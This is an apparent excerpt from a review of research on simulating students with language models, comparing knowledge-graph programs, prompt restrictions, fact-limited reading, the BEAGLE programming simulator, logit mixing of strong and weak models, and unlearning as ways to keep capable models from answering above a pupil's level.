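In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary program to decide whether a simulated pupil answers correctly and which option the pupil picks. A language model then writes the pupil's explanation. They call the method a Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph, and preparing it involves four tasks.

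They began with a curriculum graph, which breaks an algebra textbook into 864 facts. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in "making unit conversions – has step 1 – multiply by a unit fraction". Of these, 461 are definitions, 302 are steps in a procedure, and 101 link a task to a method or idea it needs.

Next, they took 379 algebra questions from the SAT and listed the facts each official solution uses, which they call the question's chain. A language model proposed the chains and people checked them. They used the same method to make a third list, which matches particular failed steps to the wrong options those steps would produce.

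Finally, they wrote the pupils' profiles, which assign a mastery probability to each of the 864 facts. The probabilities are between 0.85 and 0.99 for a near-expert, between 0.50 and 0.70 for an average pupil, and between 0.10 and 0.30 for a struggling pupil. A fourth pupil is weak on the first two chapters and fairly strong on the rest, and a fifth is strong on the first two chapters and weak on the rest.

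To answer a question, the program works through the chain:

1. It draws at random whether the pupil knows each fact, using the fact's mastery probability.
2. If the pupil knows the fact, it draws again, with a 5% chance of a slip.
3. It ignores failures on definitions, which can only make the pupil's explanation sound less certain.
4. It marks the answer correct only if every remaining step succeeded.
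5. If the answer is wrong, it picks the option matched to the failed step, where the rules provide one, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random.
6. It gives the language model the result of each step and the chosen option, and the model explains the choice in the pupil's voice.

The slip comes from Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. The fourth step comes from DINA, a model that psychologists use to diagnose skills from test answers. In DINA, a pupil is expected to answer a question correctly only if they have every skill it requires.

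### Alan's petrol

One of the SAT questions concerns a man called Alan, who drives 100 miles a week in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon. Petrol costs $4 a gallon, and he wants to spend $5 a week less on it. The pupil has to pick the equation that gives the number of miles, m, he should cut:

- A: (25/4)m = 95
- B: (25/4)m = 5
- C: (4/25)m = 95
- D: (4/25)m = 5

Each mile costs 4/25 of a dollar, or 16 cents, so the answer is D.

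The chain has six facts. One is the definition of a variable, which doesn't count. Two concern converting units, and three concern turning a sentence into an equation: finding the words that mean "equals", translating what comes before them, and translating what comes after. A mistake in the unit conversion leads to B, where the fraction is upside down. A mistake in translating the sentence leads to C. Option A requires both mistakes.

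A step succeeds if the pupil knows it and doesn't slip. If the mastery probability is p, that happens with probability 0.95p, and all five steps succeed with probability (0.95p)⁵.

| Profile | Average mastery | One step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-expert | 0.92 | 87% | 51% |
| Average | 0.60 | 57% | 6% |
| Struggling | 0.20 | 19% | 0.02% |

The solution also requires combining dollars per gallon with miles per gallon to get dollars per mile, a step the textbook never states. An and colleagues count such steps too, so the near-expert's true figure is closer to 45%.

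These probabilities depend heavily on how finely someone divides the solution. If the graph treated translating the sentence as one fact instead of three, the solution would have three counted steps, and the same near-expert would answer the same question correctly 67% of the time instead of 51%. Real pupils who can translate one side of a sentence can usually translate the other, but the program draws each step separately.

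### How the struggling pupil scores 44%

The struggling profile would almost never solve Alan's problem, yet it gets 44.1% of all the questions right. An and colleagues don't explain this figure, but their other results make it possible to work out roughly where it comes from.

Much of the struggling pupil's score comes from guessing. The simplest version of the program gives a pupil who fails a step a 25% chance of answering correctly anyway, and the scores suggest that later versions do too. Before the program began ignoring definitions, the struggling pupil scored between about 25% and 27%, which is what guessing alone would give.

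If x is the share of questions the pupil solves without guessing, then x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.441, so x is about 25%. That is too high for a pupil with an average mastery of 0.20, who gets through a question with one counted step 19% of the time and a question with two less than 4% of the time. Most likely, some chains consist only of definitions, which the program ignores, so no step can fail and every pupil gets those questions right. About one question in twelve would have to be like this if all the others had just one counted step, and more if they had several.

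The pupil who is weak on later chapters shows the same thing more clearly. This pupil's mastery of the later facts is at most 0.35, so even the best-known step should succeed only about a third of the time. But the pupil correctly answered 62.5% of the questions that use only later chapters, which means solving about half of them without guessing. The pupil did worse, at 48.3%, on questions that mix early and later material, because those questions need longer chains of steps.

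An and colleagues ignore definitions because even weak students usually remember them. That is reasonable when a question also tests something else, but if it tests only a definition, a struggling student will answer correctly even though nothing in the profile supports that answer.

### Seven prompts and a set of random errors

An and colleagues compared their method with seven ways of prompting a model directly and with a control. The control gave each profile about as many wrong answers as their method did, but on randomly chosen questions. All the main comparisons used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

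| Method | Near-expert | Average | Struggling | Weak early chapters | Weak later chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the student | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona, step-by-step reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona, two worked examples | 100 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Skill level from 1 to 5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.7 | – | – |
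| Skill list, model answers as the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Skill list, model predicts the student | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Random errors | 85.9 | 57.8 | 44.6 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Knowledge graph | 85.2 | 57.8 | 44.1 | 48.5 | 59.9 |

Here too, asking the model to predict a student's answers worked better than asking it to play the student, but the answers it predicted for a struggling student were still 86.5% correct. An and colleagues tried the persona with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and neither ever scored below 99%.

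The comparison by An and colleagues suggests that a vague description of a pupil's weaknesses barely affects a model on questions it finds easy. Their own conclusion, that prompting can't hold a capable model below its ability, is too strong. The fraction study did so with prompts alone, and Apartsin and colleagues did so by adding examples to their instructions. The skill lists in An and colleagues' comparison were less detailed. They covered only five broad areas, such as "linear functions", and marked each as mastered, shaky or not learned. An and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the worked examples that Lu and Wang had used for each skill.

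The random errors are the most useful part of the comparison because they show how little can be learned from the scores alone. On a measure of whether the first three profiles are in the right order, the knowledge graph scored 0.982 and the random errors 0.979, so telling them apart requires looking at where the mistakes fall.

An and colleagues used the skill labels that the College Board, which runs the SAT, gives its questions, and subtracted each pupil's error rate on strong skills from the error rate on weak ones. With the knowledge graph, the difference was 21.7 percentage points for the pupil weak on early chapters and 7.9 for the one weak on later chapters. The best prompt reached 3 points, and the random errors gave 6.2 and 0.1 points respectively. Since chance alone could produce a difference of 6.2 points, the 7.9 is weak evidence, but the 21.7 is convincing.

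### What each part of the program adds

An and colleagues also built up the program in four versions to see what each part contributed. The first version made one draw for each fact and counted every fact. Even so, it separated the five profiles widely.

Adding slips lowered the near-expert's score by 9.5 percentage points and the others' scores by at most 2.1. Slips can occur only on known steps, and the near-expert knows most steps.

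Ignoring definitions had the largest effect, raising the near-expert's score by 14 points and the others' by 16.6 to 19.5, which slightly narrowed the gap between them. An and colleagues describe this as the biggest gain in fidelity, but whether the higher scores are more realistic depends on how real pupils with these profiles would do, which nobody has measured.

The last version added the matched wrong answers. As intended, this changed no scores, since it only replaces one wrong option with another. But it applied in only 19 of the 1,895 cases, or about one in forty of all wrong answers. The rule seems to apply so rarely because it covers only errors in carrying out a step that the pupil knows. For example, a pupil who doesn't know how to convert units gets a random wrong option, even though that pupil would be expected to turn the fraction upside down.

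### What is built in

The near-expert beats the average pupil, who beats the struggling one, but this order follows from the formula. The chance of a correct answer is a product of mastery probabilities, so raising any of them can't lower it. The result shows only that the program works as written, as does the finding that facts with lower mastery appear in questions with more errors. The College Board labels provide a better test because An and colleagues didn't write them.

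An and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real student's answers in the profiles or the evaluation, so they can't say whether a pupil who knows a fifth of the algebra curriculum would score 44%, 30% or 60%. The fraction study is much stronger in this respect, although a language model made every decision in it.

The mastery probabilities also describe a misconception poorly. In Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, 0.60 expresses a program's uncertainty about a pupil who either knows the skill or doesn't. An and colleagues' program makes a new draw for every question, so the average pupil may know how to convert units in one question and not know it in the next. This makes the pupil more like Carl, whose errors fall anywhere, than like Ana, who always takes the smaller digit from the larger. Two easy improvements would be to draw once for each pupil and keep the result, and to apply the matched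 wrong answers to steps the pupil doesn't know.

Separating deciding from narrating worked as intended. In all 1,895 cases, the model's explanation gave the answer the program had chosen, so the model never corrected the pupil's answer. However, An and colleagues checked only that the answers agreed, so a pupil who chooses B could still explain unit conversion in the language of a textbook.

The method also needs a chain for every question before a pupil can answer it, and An and colleagues say that preparing these takes substantial human effort even with a model's help. The method suits a test, where someone writes the questions in advance. But a teacher talking to Raphael may ask how he got 63, whether he could draw the problem, or what would happen if the top number were smaller, and no one will have prepared chains for these questions. BEAGLE, which also tracks mastery, deals with longer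 programming tasks and was not part of the comparison.

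## Limiting what the model can see and do at each step

A pipeline can let the model, rather than a program, decide the answer, and control what the model sees and what its task is. Some of these restrictions remove information from the prompt, while others leave it there and tell the model not to use it. Builders tend to call both kinds constraints, but only removal works even when the model fails to follow instructions.

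### Removing a secret or asking the model to keep it

A program can remove the forbidden fact from the prompt, so Zhang also compared the two approaches. These scenes included speech the character couldn't hear or understand, actions they couldn't see, and private messages to others. When the prompt contained the full scene, the open-weight models' leakage averaged 60.7 percentage points above guessing.

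A program then replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Leakage fell to zero, and the characters passed on permitted facts as often as before. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but the characters mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the program described it.

Having the model do the filtering was less reliable. When Zhang asked models to list what the character could perceive before answering, leakage fell by about 65% on average. Models that kept the hidden fact off their lists then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included it on 91% of its lists for speech the character couldn't understand. Filters written by models could also remove too much. Qwen3.8-27B's filter reduced one sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood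 Japanese.

Zhang's program needs accurate records of who can perceive what, which games usually keep. It also only helps with facts that arrive through the prompt. A program could hide a teacher's worked example from Raphael, but the model learned borrowing in training, so deleting text from the prompt wouldn't remove that knowledge. Reading tests fall in between, since most of what a pupil needs is in a text that a program can take away.

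### Norwegian pupils and their perfect imitators

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six. In a 45-minute session, each pupil repeatedly chose one of two short texts and answered questions about it. The tests produced 71,789 answers to 750 questions on 156 texts. Most of the questions (668) asked pupils to find information in the text. The other 82 asked them to combine points from different places or to judge the text as a whole.

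Balog and Bakken split the 80 classes in half. The simulations had to match the 1,198 pupils in one half, who averaged 68.7%. The other half averaged 66.1% and served as a baseline for how closely one group of real pupils resembles another.

Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one of the 1,198 real pupils. Each model was instructed to answer as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11 and told that the pupil might not always be right. The six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Giving two of them the instructions in Norwegian lowered their scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

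Balog and Bakken used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the spread of scores as well as the average. It measures how much knowing a pupil's score reduces uncertainty about whether the pupil is real or simulated, if both are equally likely beforehand. It is 0 if both groups have the same mix of scores and highest if they have no scores in common.

The divergence between the two halves of real pupils was 0.006, compared with 0.634 to 0.773 for the persona-prompted models. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but its divergence of 0.518 was lower than any model's.

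This paradox, as Balog and Bakken call it, has a fairly simple explanation. Every simulated pupil had the same description, so only the choice of questions and chance could make their scores differ. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, neither can change the scores much, whereas guessing makes them vary more.

### Four facts and no text

The Cognitively Bounded User Simulator calls the model twice. In the first call, the model reads the text and writes down at most C facts, with instructions not to answer anything yet. The program then removes the text, so in the second call the model sees only the question and those facts, and answers as a 10- or 11-year-old pupil.

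There are two versions, which imitate different ways of taking a test:

- In single-pass reading, the model picks out the most important facts before seeing any questions. It then answers every question on the text from the same facts.
- In targeted scanning, the model sees a question first and searches the text for facts that bear on it.

One text describes unusual New Year's traditions, and a question asks what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. A reader who goes through the text only once may have kept four facts about other countries and have to guess, while one who scans it for Brazil will probably find the right sentence.

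Balog and Bakken took C from psychology instead of tuning it to the pupils' scores. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold about four chunks of information in working memory, and children of this age can hold no more than that. Balog and Bakken therefore set C to 4 for single-pass reading and to 2 for scanning, the smallest number that lets a reader combine two points in a text.

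Choosing C in advance makes the results more convincing, although the psychology applies only loosely. A chunk is not the same as a fact, and a pupil who has just finished a page remembers more of it than working memory can hold. When Balog and Bakken tried other values of C on two of the models, four facts was about the best setting for matching the scores with single-pass reading, and one fact worked better than two for scanning.

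The table shows how far each model's average was from the real pupils' average, in percentage points. It also shows how well the questions' difficulty for simulated pupils correlated with their difficulty for real pupils, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Distance, persona | Distance, scanning | Distance, single pass | Correlation, persona | Correlation, scanning | Correlation, single pass |
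|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.301 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 0.326 | 0.417 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 0.315 | 0.415 | 0.355 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 0.255 | 0.397 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 0.290 | 0.454 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 | 0.246 | 0.285 | 0.236 |

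Single-pass reading brought the averages much closer, and the divergence fell to between 0.086 and 0.188. Scanning had a much smaller effect on the averages, probably because most of the questions need only one fact, which the model is very good at finding.

Neither version came close to matching real pupils on question difficulty. The two halves of real pupils had a correlation of 0.895, while the best simulation reached 0.455. Random guessing reached 0.409 without reading anything, and only four of the twelve combinations of model and reading strategy beat it. Guessing probably scores this high because of the question formats. It gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right boxes when several answers are correct, and real pupils also found those multiple-answer questions hardest.

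The best evidence for the method comes from the 82 questions that required more than finding information, where scanning raised the correlation from 0.279 to 0.556 with Llama and from 0.405 to 0.594 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A realistic restriction ought to help here, since a limit of two facts should matter most when a question needs several. But Balog and Bakken give no figure for guessing on these questions alone.

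### Random facts and random mistakes

Balog and Bakken ran three controls on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the first, the prompt described a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right. In the second, a program randomly changed correct persona-prompted answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the real pupils' average. In the third, the model listed twelve important facts from the text and the program kept four of them at random.

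The rank correlation used here depends only on the order of the questions from easiest to hardest. It was 0.845 between the two halves of the real pupils.

| Method | Llama: distance | Llama: divergence | Llama: rank correlation | Gemini: distance | Gemini: divergence | Gemini: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.179 | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.220 |
| Told to get two in three right | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.210 | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.320 |
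| Random mistakes | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Four random facts from twelve | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.266 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| Single pass, four facts | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.297 | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.295 |

The random mistakes matched the average because the program stopped when they did. They also matched the spread of scores almost as well as single-pass reading did, although Balog and Bakken say the random mistakes failed to reproduce it. A realistic spread is therefore weak evidence of a realistic reader. The random mistakes did much worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, as one would expect of errors unrelated to the text.

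Keeping four random facts worked about as well as keeping the four the model ranked most important. Balog and Bakken conclude that the number of facts matters more than which ones the reader keeps. But the random four came from twelve that a very good reader had already selected. A real ten-year-old might remember a funny detail and miss the main point, and the experiment didn't test that.

Telling Llama to get two-thirds of the questions right had almost no effect. Gemini followed the same instruction well enough to come within 7.3 points of the real average, and it ranked the questions slightly better than single-pass reading did. Because an instruction that works on one model may not work on another, developers need to test it on each model.

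### What gets past a deleted text

The model still knows something about the subject after the text is removed. If the four facts leave out Brazil, the model can still choose red underwear, either because it has read about the custom elsewhere or because people associate red with love. It can also rule out implausible answers better than a child would. Balog and Bakken didn't test a reader with no facts, which would have shown how many questions the models could answer without them.

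The first call has a different problem. The model still gets the whole text, and only the prompt instructs it to read like a child, but it selects facts expertly and paraphrases them accurately. In targeted scanning it also gets the question, so it can work out the answer and write down the fact that reveals it.

Balog and Bakken acknowledge most of this. They claim only that limiting the amount of information makes the results more like those of real pupils, not that the program reads or remembers as a child does. All 1,198 simulated pupils also have the same memory limit, so the method can't yet represent differences between strong and weak readers. They sensibly suggest giving pupils different limits in future work.

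### A novice programmer in four parts

A pupil writing a program works for much longer than one answering a reading question, and can get stuck, run the code and try again. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a student doing this kind of work. The student's main task is to write Python code for a particle moving under gravity and drag, with up to 30 steps to pass 24 tests.

BEAGLE restricts the model in four ways, and only one of them removes information.

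| Restriction | What it does | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Decides what the student is doing and for how long | Expert code, because the model still writes it |
| Injected gap | Tells the model that the student has never heard of a concept | The concept, which the model still knows |
| Hidden error message | Removes the message while the student is impulsively trying things | The cause of the error, which the model may see by reading the code |
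| Planner and writer | Has one call plan the next move and another write the code | A correct fix, in either the plan or the code |

The controller is an ordinary program that moves the student between planning, trying things, monitoring progress and reflecting. Within each phase, the student writes code, debugs it or assesses the result. Wang and colleagues took the timing from logs of nine real sessions, split by final score into stronger and weaker groups. In the monitoring phase, for example, weaker students who were debugging kept debugging 87% of the time, compared with 40% for stronger students.

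BEAGLE draws a duration for each phase when the phase begins. Giving the student the same chance of leaving at every step would be simplest, but it can't produce as much variation as weaker students showed. When they were trying things, they either stopped quickly or got stuck for a long time. BEAGLE also interrupts the student at random, making them ask for help, usually around the middle of the session, or drift off the task, usually later.

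BEAGLE combines the gaps with a running estimate of the student's skills, based on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. When the program blocks a skill, the prompt describes it as one the student has "NEVER heard of and CANNOT use". A tutor's hint about that skill lifts the block, but practice can't. This builds selective updating into the program, at least for hints from BEAGLE's own tutor, where the skill being addressed is known.

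In one example, the task requires the sine and cosine of an angle, but the program has blocked Python's maths library. The simulated student makes up its own formulas, dividing the angle by 90 to get the sine and subtracting the result from 1 to get the cosine. For 30 degrees, this gives a sine of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues call this "genuine ignorance", but the student knows which functions are missing, and the made-up functions are exactly right at 0 and 90 degrees. This isn't strictly a leak, because the block covered only the library and not trigonometry. Still, the student looks more like an expert coping without a tool than a beginner who doesn't know the tool exists. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the blocks worked.

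Hiding error messages is a firmer restriction. While the student is trying things, the program replaces the error message with a note that it has omitted the output, so the model can't learn the cause from it. The model can still read the code, so BEAGLE's prompt also forbids the student to identify bugs in code that hasn't run. In a larger set of runs, stronger students spent 18% of their time trying things and weaker ones 43%, so both could see their error messages for most of the session.

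The planner and the writer are calls to the same model. The planner gives the writer a goal, a mood and an instruction for the next move. The writer can still see the existing code and any visible errors, but it is meant to carry out the plan rather than find the best solution.

### How often BEAGLE solves the problem

Wang and colleagues ran BEAGLE 50 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared it with other simulated students. CoderAgent is an earlier simulated programming student with a memory module, and SimStudent is a rule-based learner that predates language models.

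| Simulated student | Solved the task | Error types that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 100% | 7.8% |
| Prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 26.4% |
| Prompt with examples | 60% | 56.7% |
| CoderAgent | 56% | 49.6% |
| SimStudent | 0% | 92.0% |
| BEAGLE | 10% | 86.2% |

With the plain prompt, the model solved the problem in about six steps, while BEAGLE usually used all 30 without solving it. BEAGLE's behavior is closer to a beginner's, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often real students solve this task, so we can't tell whether its 10% solve rate is realistic.

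The recurrence figure is also less informative than it seems. For each run, it is the share of error types, such as a misspelled name or a failed test, that occurred at least twice. A student who finishes in six steps has little time to repeat an error, and a run with no errors counts as 0%. A student who keeps failing the tests will repeat that error type almost automatically. The measure also doesn't account for cause, so two unrelated mistakes of the same type can count as a recurrence.

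Wang and colleagues describe 86.2% as within a realistic range for novices, but the ends of that range come from the plain prompt and SimStudent, not from real novices.

### Taking BEAGLE apart

Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. When Wang and colleagues combined the planner and the writer in one call, recurrence fell from 86.2% to 65.3%, and another model's rating of how realistic the sessions looked fell from 2.44 to 1.88 out of 3. No other removal changed either figure as much.

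The split removes no information, so this is good evidence that changing the model's task can help by itself. But in Zhang's scenes, having the model write a character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character reduced leakage by only 6 percentage points.

Removing the skill estimates slightly raised recurrence, to 90.2%, and lowered the realism rating to 2.33. Removing the controller barely changed either figure, but the mix of writing, debugging and assessing then matched 23 other real sessions much less closely. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the difference rose from 0.31 to 6.81.

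Much of that increase probably comes from how Wang and colleagues labelled the data. They classified everything in the real sessions as either writing or debugging, and their formula penalises any simulated assessing extremely heavily. Spending about a third of the steps on assessing would alone produce a score near 6.81. The controller clearly affects how the student spends its time, but this number exaggerates the effect.

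### Can people tell the difference?

Wang and colleagues also asked 71 people, mostly university students, to distinguish BEAGLE's work from that of real students. Each person watched 12 animations of code being written, half of them from real students. They were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance. They correctly identified 62.2% of the real sessions but only 43.4% of the simulated ones, because they tended to judge sessions as real.

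In a statistical test, people's ability to tell them apart fell within the margin that Wang and colleagues treat as negligible, which corresponds to being right up to about 56% of the time. The test somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats all 852 judgements as independent, although each person made 12.

The animations showed only the code, not the student's running commentary. Because BEAGLE writes whole functions at once, a program had split its changes into small steps that looked like typing. Wang and colleagues point out that this added no mistakes or ideas. But it removed an obvious clue, so the result applies to BEAGLE with simulated typing added and the commentary hidden.

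One clue that gave BEAGLE away was that it imported the maths library before the code required it, whereas real students waited until they needed it. This is a small case of competence leakage, since the simulated student seems to know in advance what the solution will require.

### The same restrictions on a newer model

Wang and colleagues then ran BEAGLE on the particle task with five other backbone models, using the same prompts and program. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often students with the stronger profile solved the task than those with the weaker one.

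| Backbone model | Solved the task | Error types that recurred | Advantage of stronger profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 86.2% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 77.3% | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 65.8% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 73.5% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 73.8% | −4 |

The same simulated student solves the problem in 10% of runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88% with Gemini 3 Flash. The student's profile, gaps and timing are the same in each case, so the extra ability must come from the model.

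The profile also had surprisingly little influence. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a clear difference between stronger and weaker students. In a separate set of 440 runs, switching the student from the weaker to the stronger behaviour pattern did not significantly change how often the student solved the task. The controller can make a weak student spend longer trying things, but the code the model then writes may still be good.

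Balog and Bakken saw a milder version of this with the text removed. Under single-pass reading, GPT-5.4 was further from the real pupils than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was further than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But Mixtral was nearly as far off as GPT-5.4, so model strength doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Wang and colleagues suggest stronger controls for more capable backbones. For instance, a program could hide error messages in more phases or keep the existing code from the planner. It can't remove a model's knowledge of Python, so the injected knowledge gaps would still depend on the model following instructions.

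## Changing the model instead of the instructions

A character can't leak knowledge that its model doesn't have. Developers who can retrain a model, or change how it picks its words, can try to create that ignorance directly instead of relying on instructions to keep Raphael from using knowledge he shouldn't have. The methods range from mild ones that only train a model to act ignorant to drastic ones that train a new model on text that leaves the knowledge out.

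### Teaching Beethoven not to understand Python

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li et al., 2023), an early attempt, trained a separate copy of LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. GPT-3.5 expanded a profile of each character, usually from Wikipedia, into 1,400 to 2,200 scenes with dialogue and the character's private thoughts, and each copy was trained on its own character's scenes.

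This gave the model Beethoven's memories without removing what it already knew. When an interviewer asked how to write a quick sort (a standard sorting routine) in Python, the trained Beethoven answered. Shao and colleagues therefore added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character is baffled. With these scenes in the training data, Beethoven said he didn't understand the question and asked for an explanation.

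Shao and colleagues describe the models as "pretending to be unaware", which is more accurate than their other term for this, forgetting. The scenes make a confused reply more likely, but the training doesn't target the model's knowledge of Python. The method takes fairly little compute, about an hour per character on eight high-end graphics processors.

Training a model to profess ignorance suits Beethoven better than Raphael. Beethoven would know nothing about Python, so bafflement is always the right response. Raphael has a method for solving 182 − 125, and it gives him the wrong answer, 63. If he learned to profess ignorance whenever a problem needed borrowing, he would know too little instead of too much. A pupil's training examples therefore have to include the pupil's own wrong answers, as they did when Do and colleagues trained models for selective updating.

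### Mixing a strong model with a weak one

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS2*, leave the strong model as it is and dilute its output with that of a weak one. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. PS2 mixes the two models' scores before this step:

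mixed score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

The setting p runs from 0, which gives the weak model alone, to 1, which gives the strong model alone.

Suppose the only candidates for 182 − 125 are 57 and 63. The weak model scores them 0 and 2, and the strong model scores them 4 and 0.

| p | Mixed score for 57 | Mixed score for 63 | Probability of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
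| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 98% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities at p = 0.5 would give 55% instead of 73%. Mixing the scores gives more weight to the more certain model, here the strong one.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues always took the most likely word, so this simulated pupil would answer 63 whenever p is below one third and 57 whenever it is above. The answers to other questions switch at other values of p, so the pupil's total score rises as p does. To match a real group of students, Liu and colleagues ran the mixture at evenly spaced values of p and kept the value whose score was closest to the group's.

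The weak model needs to make sensible mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o. Some solutions were meant to show conceptual errors, where a pupil misunderstands an idea, and others procedural errors, where a pupil carries out a step wrongly. Given 12 ÷ (−4), a version trained only on conceptual errors ignored the minus sign and answered 3, while one trained only on procedural errors multiplied 12 by 4 and got 48.

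The two kinds of error may overlap more than their labels suggest. The second version treated dividing by a negative number as the same as multiplying by its absolute value, which is surely a misunderstanding. The prompt for conceptual errors also included an instruction to look for the most likely *procedural* error, apparently by mistake.

### What the mixture gets right

The PS2 students' scores on maths questions from Eedi followed the intended order of ability with three, five or seven levels, while prompted students' scores sometimes didn't. When Liu and colleagues controlled ability by listing what the student knew, the students with the shortest lists scored highest, perhaps because long lists distracted the model from the question.

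PS2 was also better at judging which questions are hard. With a strong model of 3 billion parameters, its estimates had a still modest correlation of 0.44 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.38 for a prompt that gave the student's level as a number.

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the small model with random noise. They measured the distance between simulated and real answers to science questions, where lower is better. On unfamiliar topics, noise scored 44.2, the small model without any training on errors scored 36.9, and PS2 scored 32.9. On another measure of similarity, the small model without that training slightly beat PS2. So most of the benefit over noise seems to come from using a small model, and less from training it to make a student's mistakes.

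PS2's main weakness is that it describes a student with a single number, p. On tests where Ana and Ben get the same score despite having different misconceptions, PS2 would give them the same p and therefore the same answers. A developer could train a separate weak model for each misconception, but as p rose, the misconception would fade from some problems before others for reasons unrelated to teaching.

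The method also requires running both models for every word. The models must share a vocabulary, and the developer needs access to their scores, so the method is mainly for open models.

### A weaker model for a weaker student

If a strong model plays weak students badly, a developer could use a weaker one. Que, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of having one powerful model play a whole class in *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*. They tested their alternative on 300 students from a university database course, divided equally among low, middle and high ability ranges.

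They first had 35 language models answer the course's exercises. A small neural network then estimated how well each student and model had mastered each of 98 concepts, treating the models as extra students. They paired each real student with the model whose profile was most similar, and that model played the student on later exercises. Each simulated student also had a memory of the real student's earlier answers.

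Que and colleagues measured how often the simulation was right when the student was right, and how often it was wrong when the student was wrong. Their combined score averages these two figures, then lowers the result if they are far apart. The table shows a selection of models. The last row, which is not from the study, shows what a coin toss would score.

| Who played the students | Right when the student was right | Wrong when the student was wrong | Combined score |
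|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 83.5% | 16.8% | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.5% | 31.1% | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.7% | 39.7% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 59.2% | 0.446 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0% | 86.2% | 0.127 |
| A matched model for each student | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.505 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.500 |

The case against using a single strong model to simulate students is convincing. GPT-5-Mini answered about 83% of questions correctly whether the real student had got them right or wrong, so we can learn almost nothing about the student from its answers. It reproduced only 14.9% of the weakest students' wrong answers, even when any wrong answer counted as a match.

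The case for matching is much weaker, because the matched models did barely better than chance. In a smaller mathematics test, they scored 0.455, which is below chance. Matching made the simulated students wrong about as often as they were right, but it hardly helped predict which questions a student would miss.

The problem may come partly from Que and colleagues' use of cosine similarity to compare profiles. This measure compares the pattern of strengths and ignores their overall level, so a student with mastery of 0.2 and 0.4 on two concepts perfectly matches a model with 0.4 and 0.8. That could explain why the simulated versions of the weakest students got roughly 48% to 57% of questions right, while those of the strongest students got only 45% to 48%.

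A weak model also has different weaknesses from a student's. Llama-3.2-3B could answer 48% of the exercises by itself, but when it played students, it correctly answered only 12% of the exercises those students had got right. It probably had trouble playing the role as well as answering the questions. And the method needs a record of each student's past answers, so it can't create a new pupil like Raphael from a description.

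### Unlearning Python

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Developers mostly want it for deleting private data or dangerous knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used it to turn Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into a Python beginner.

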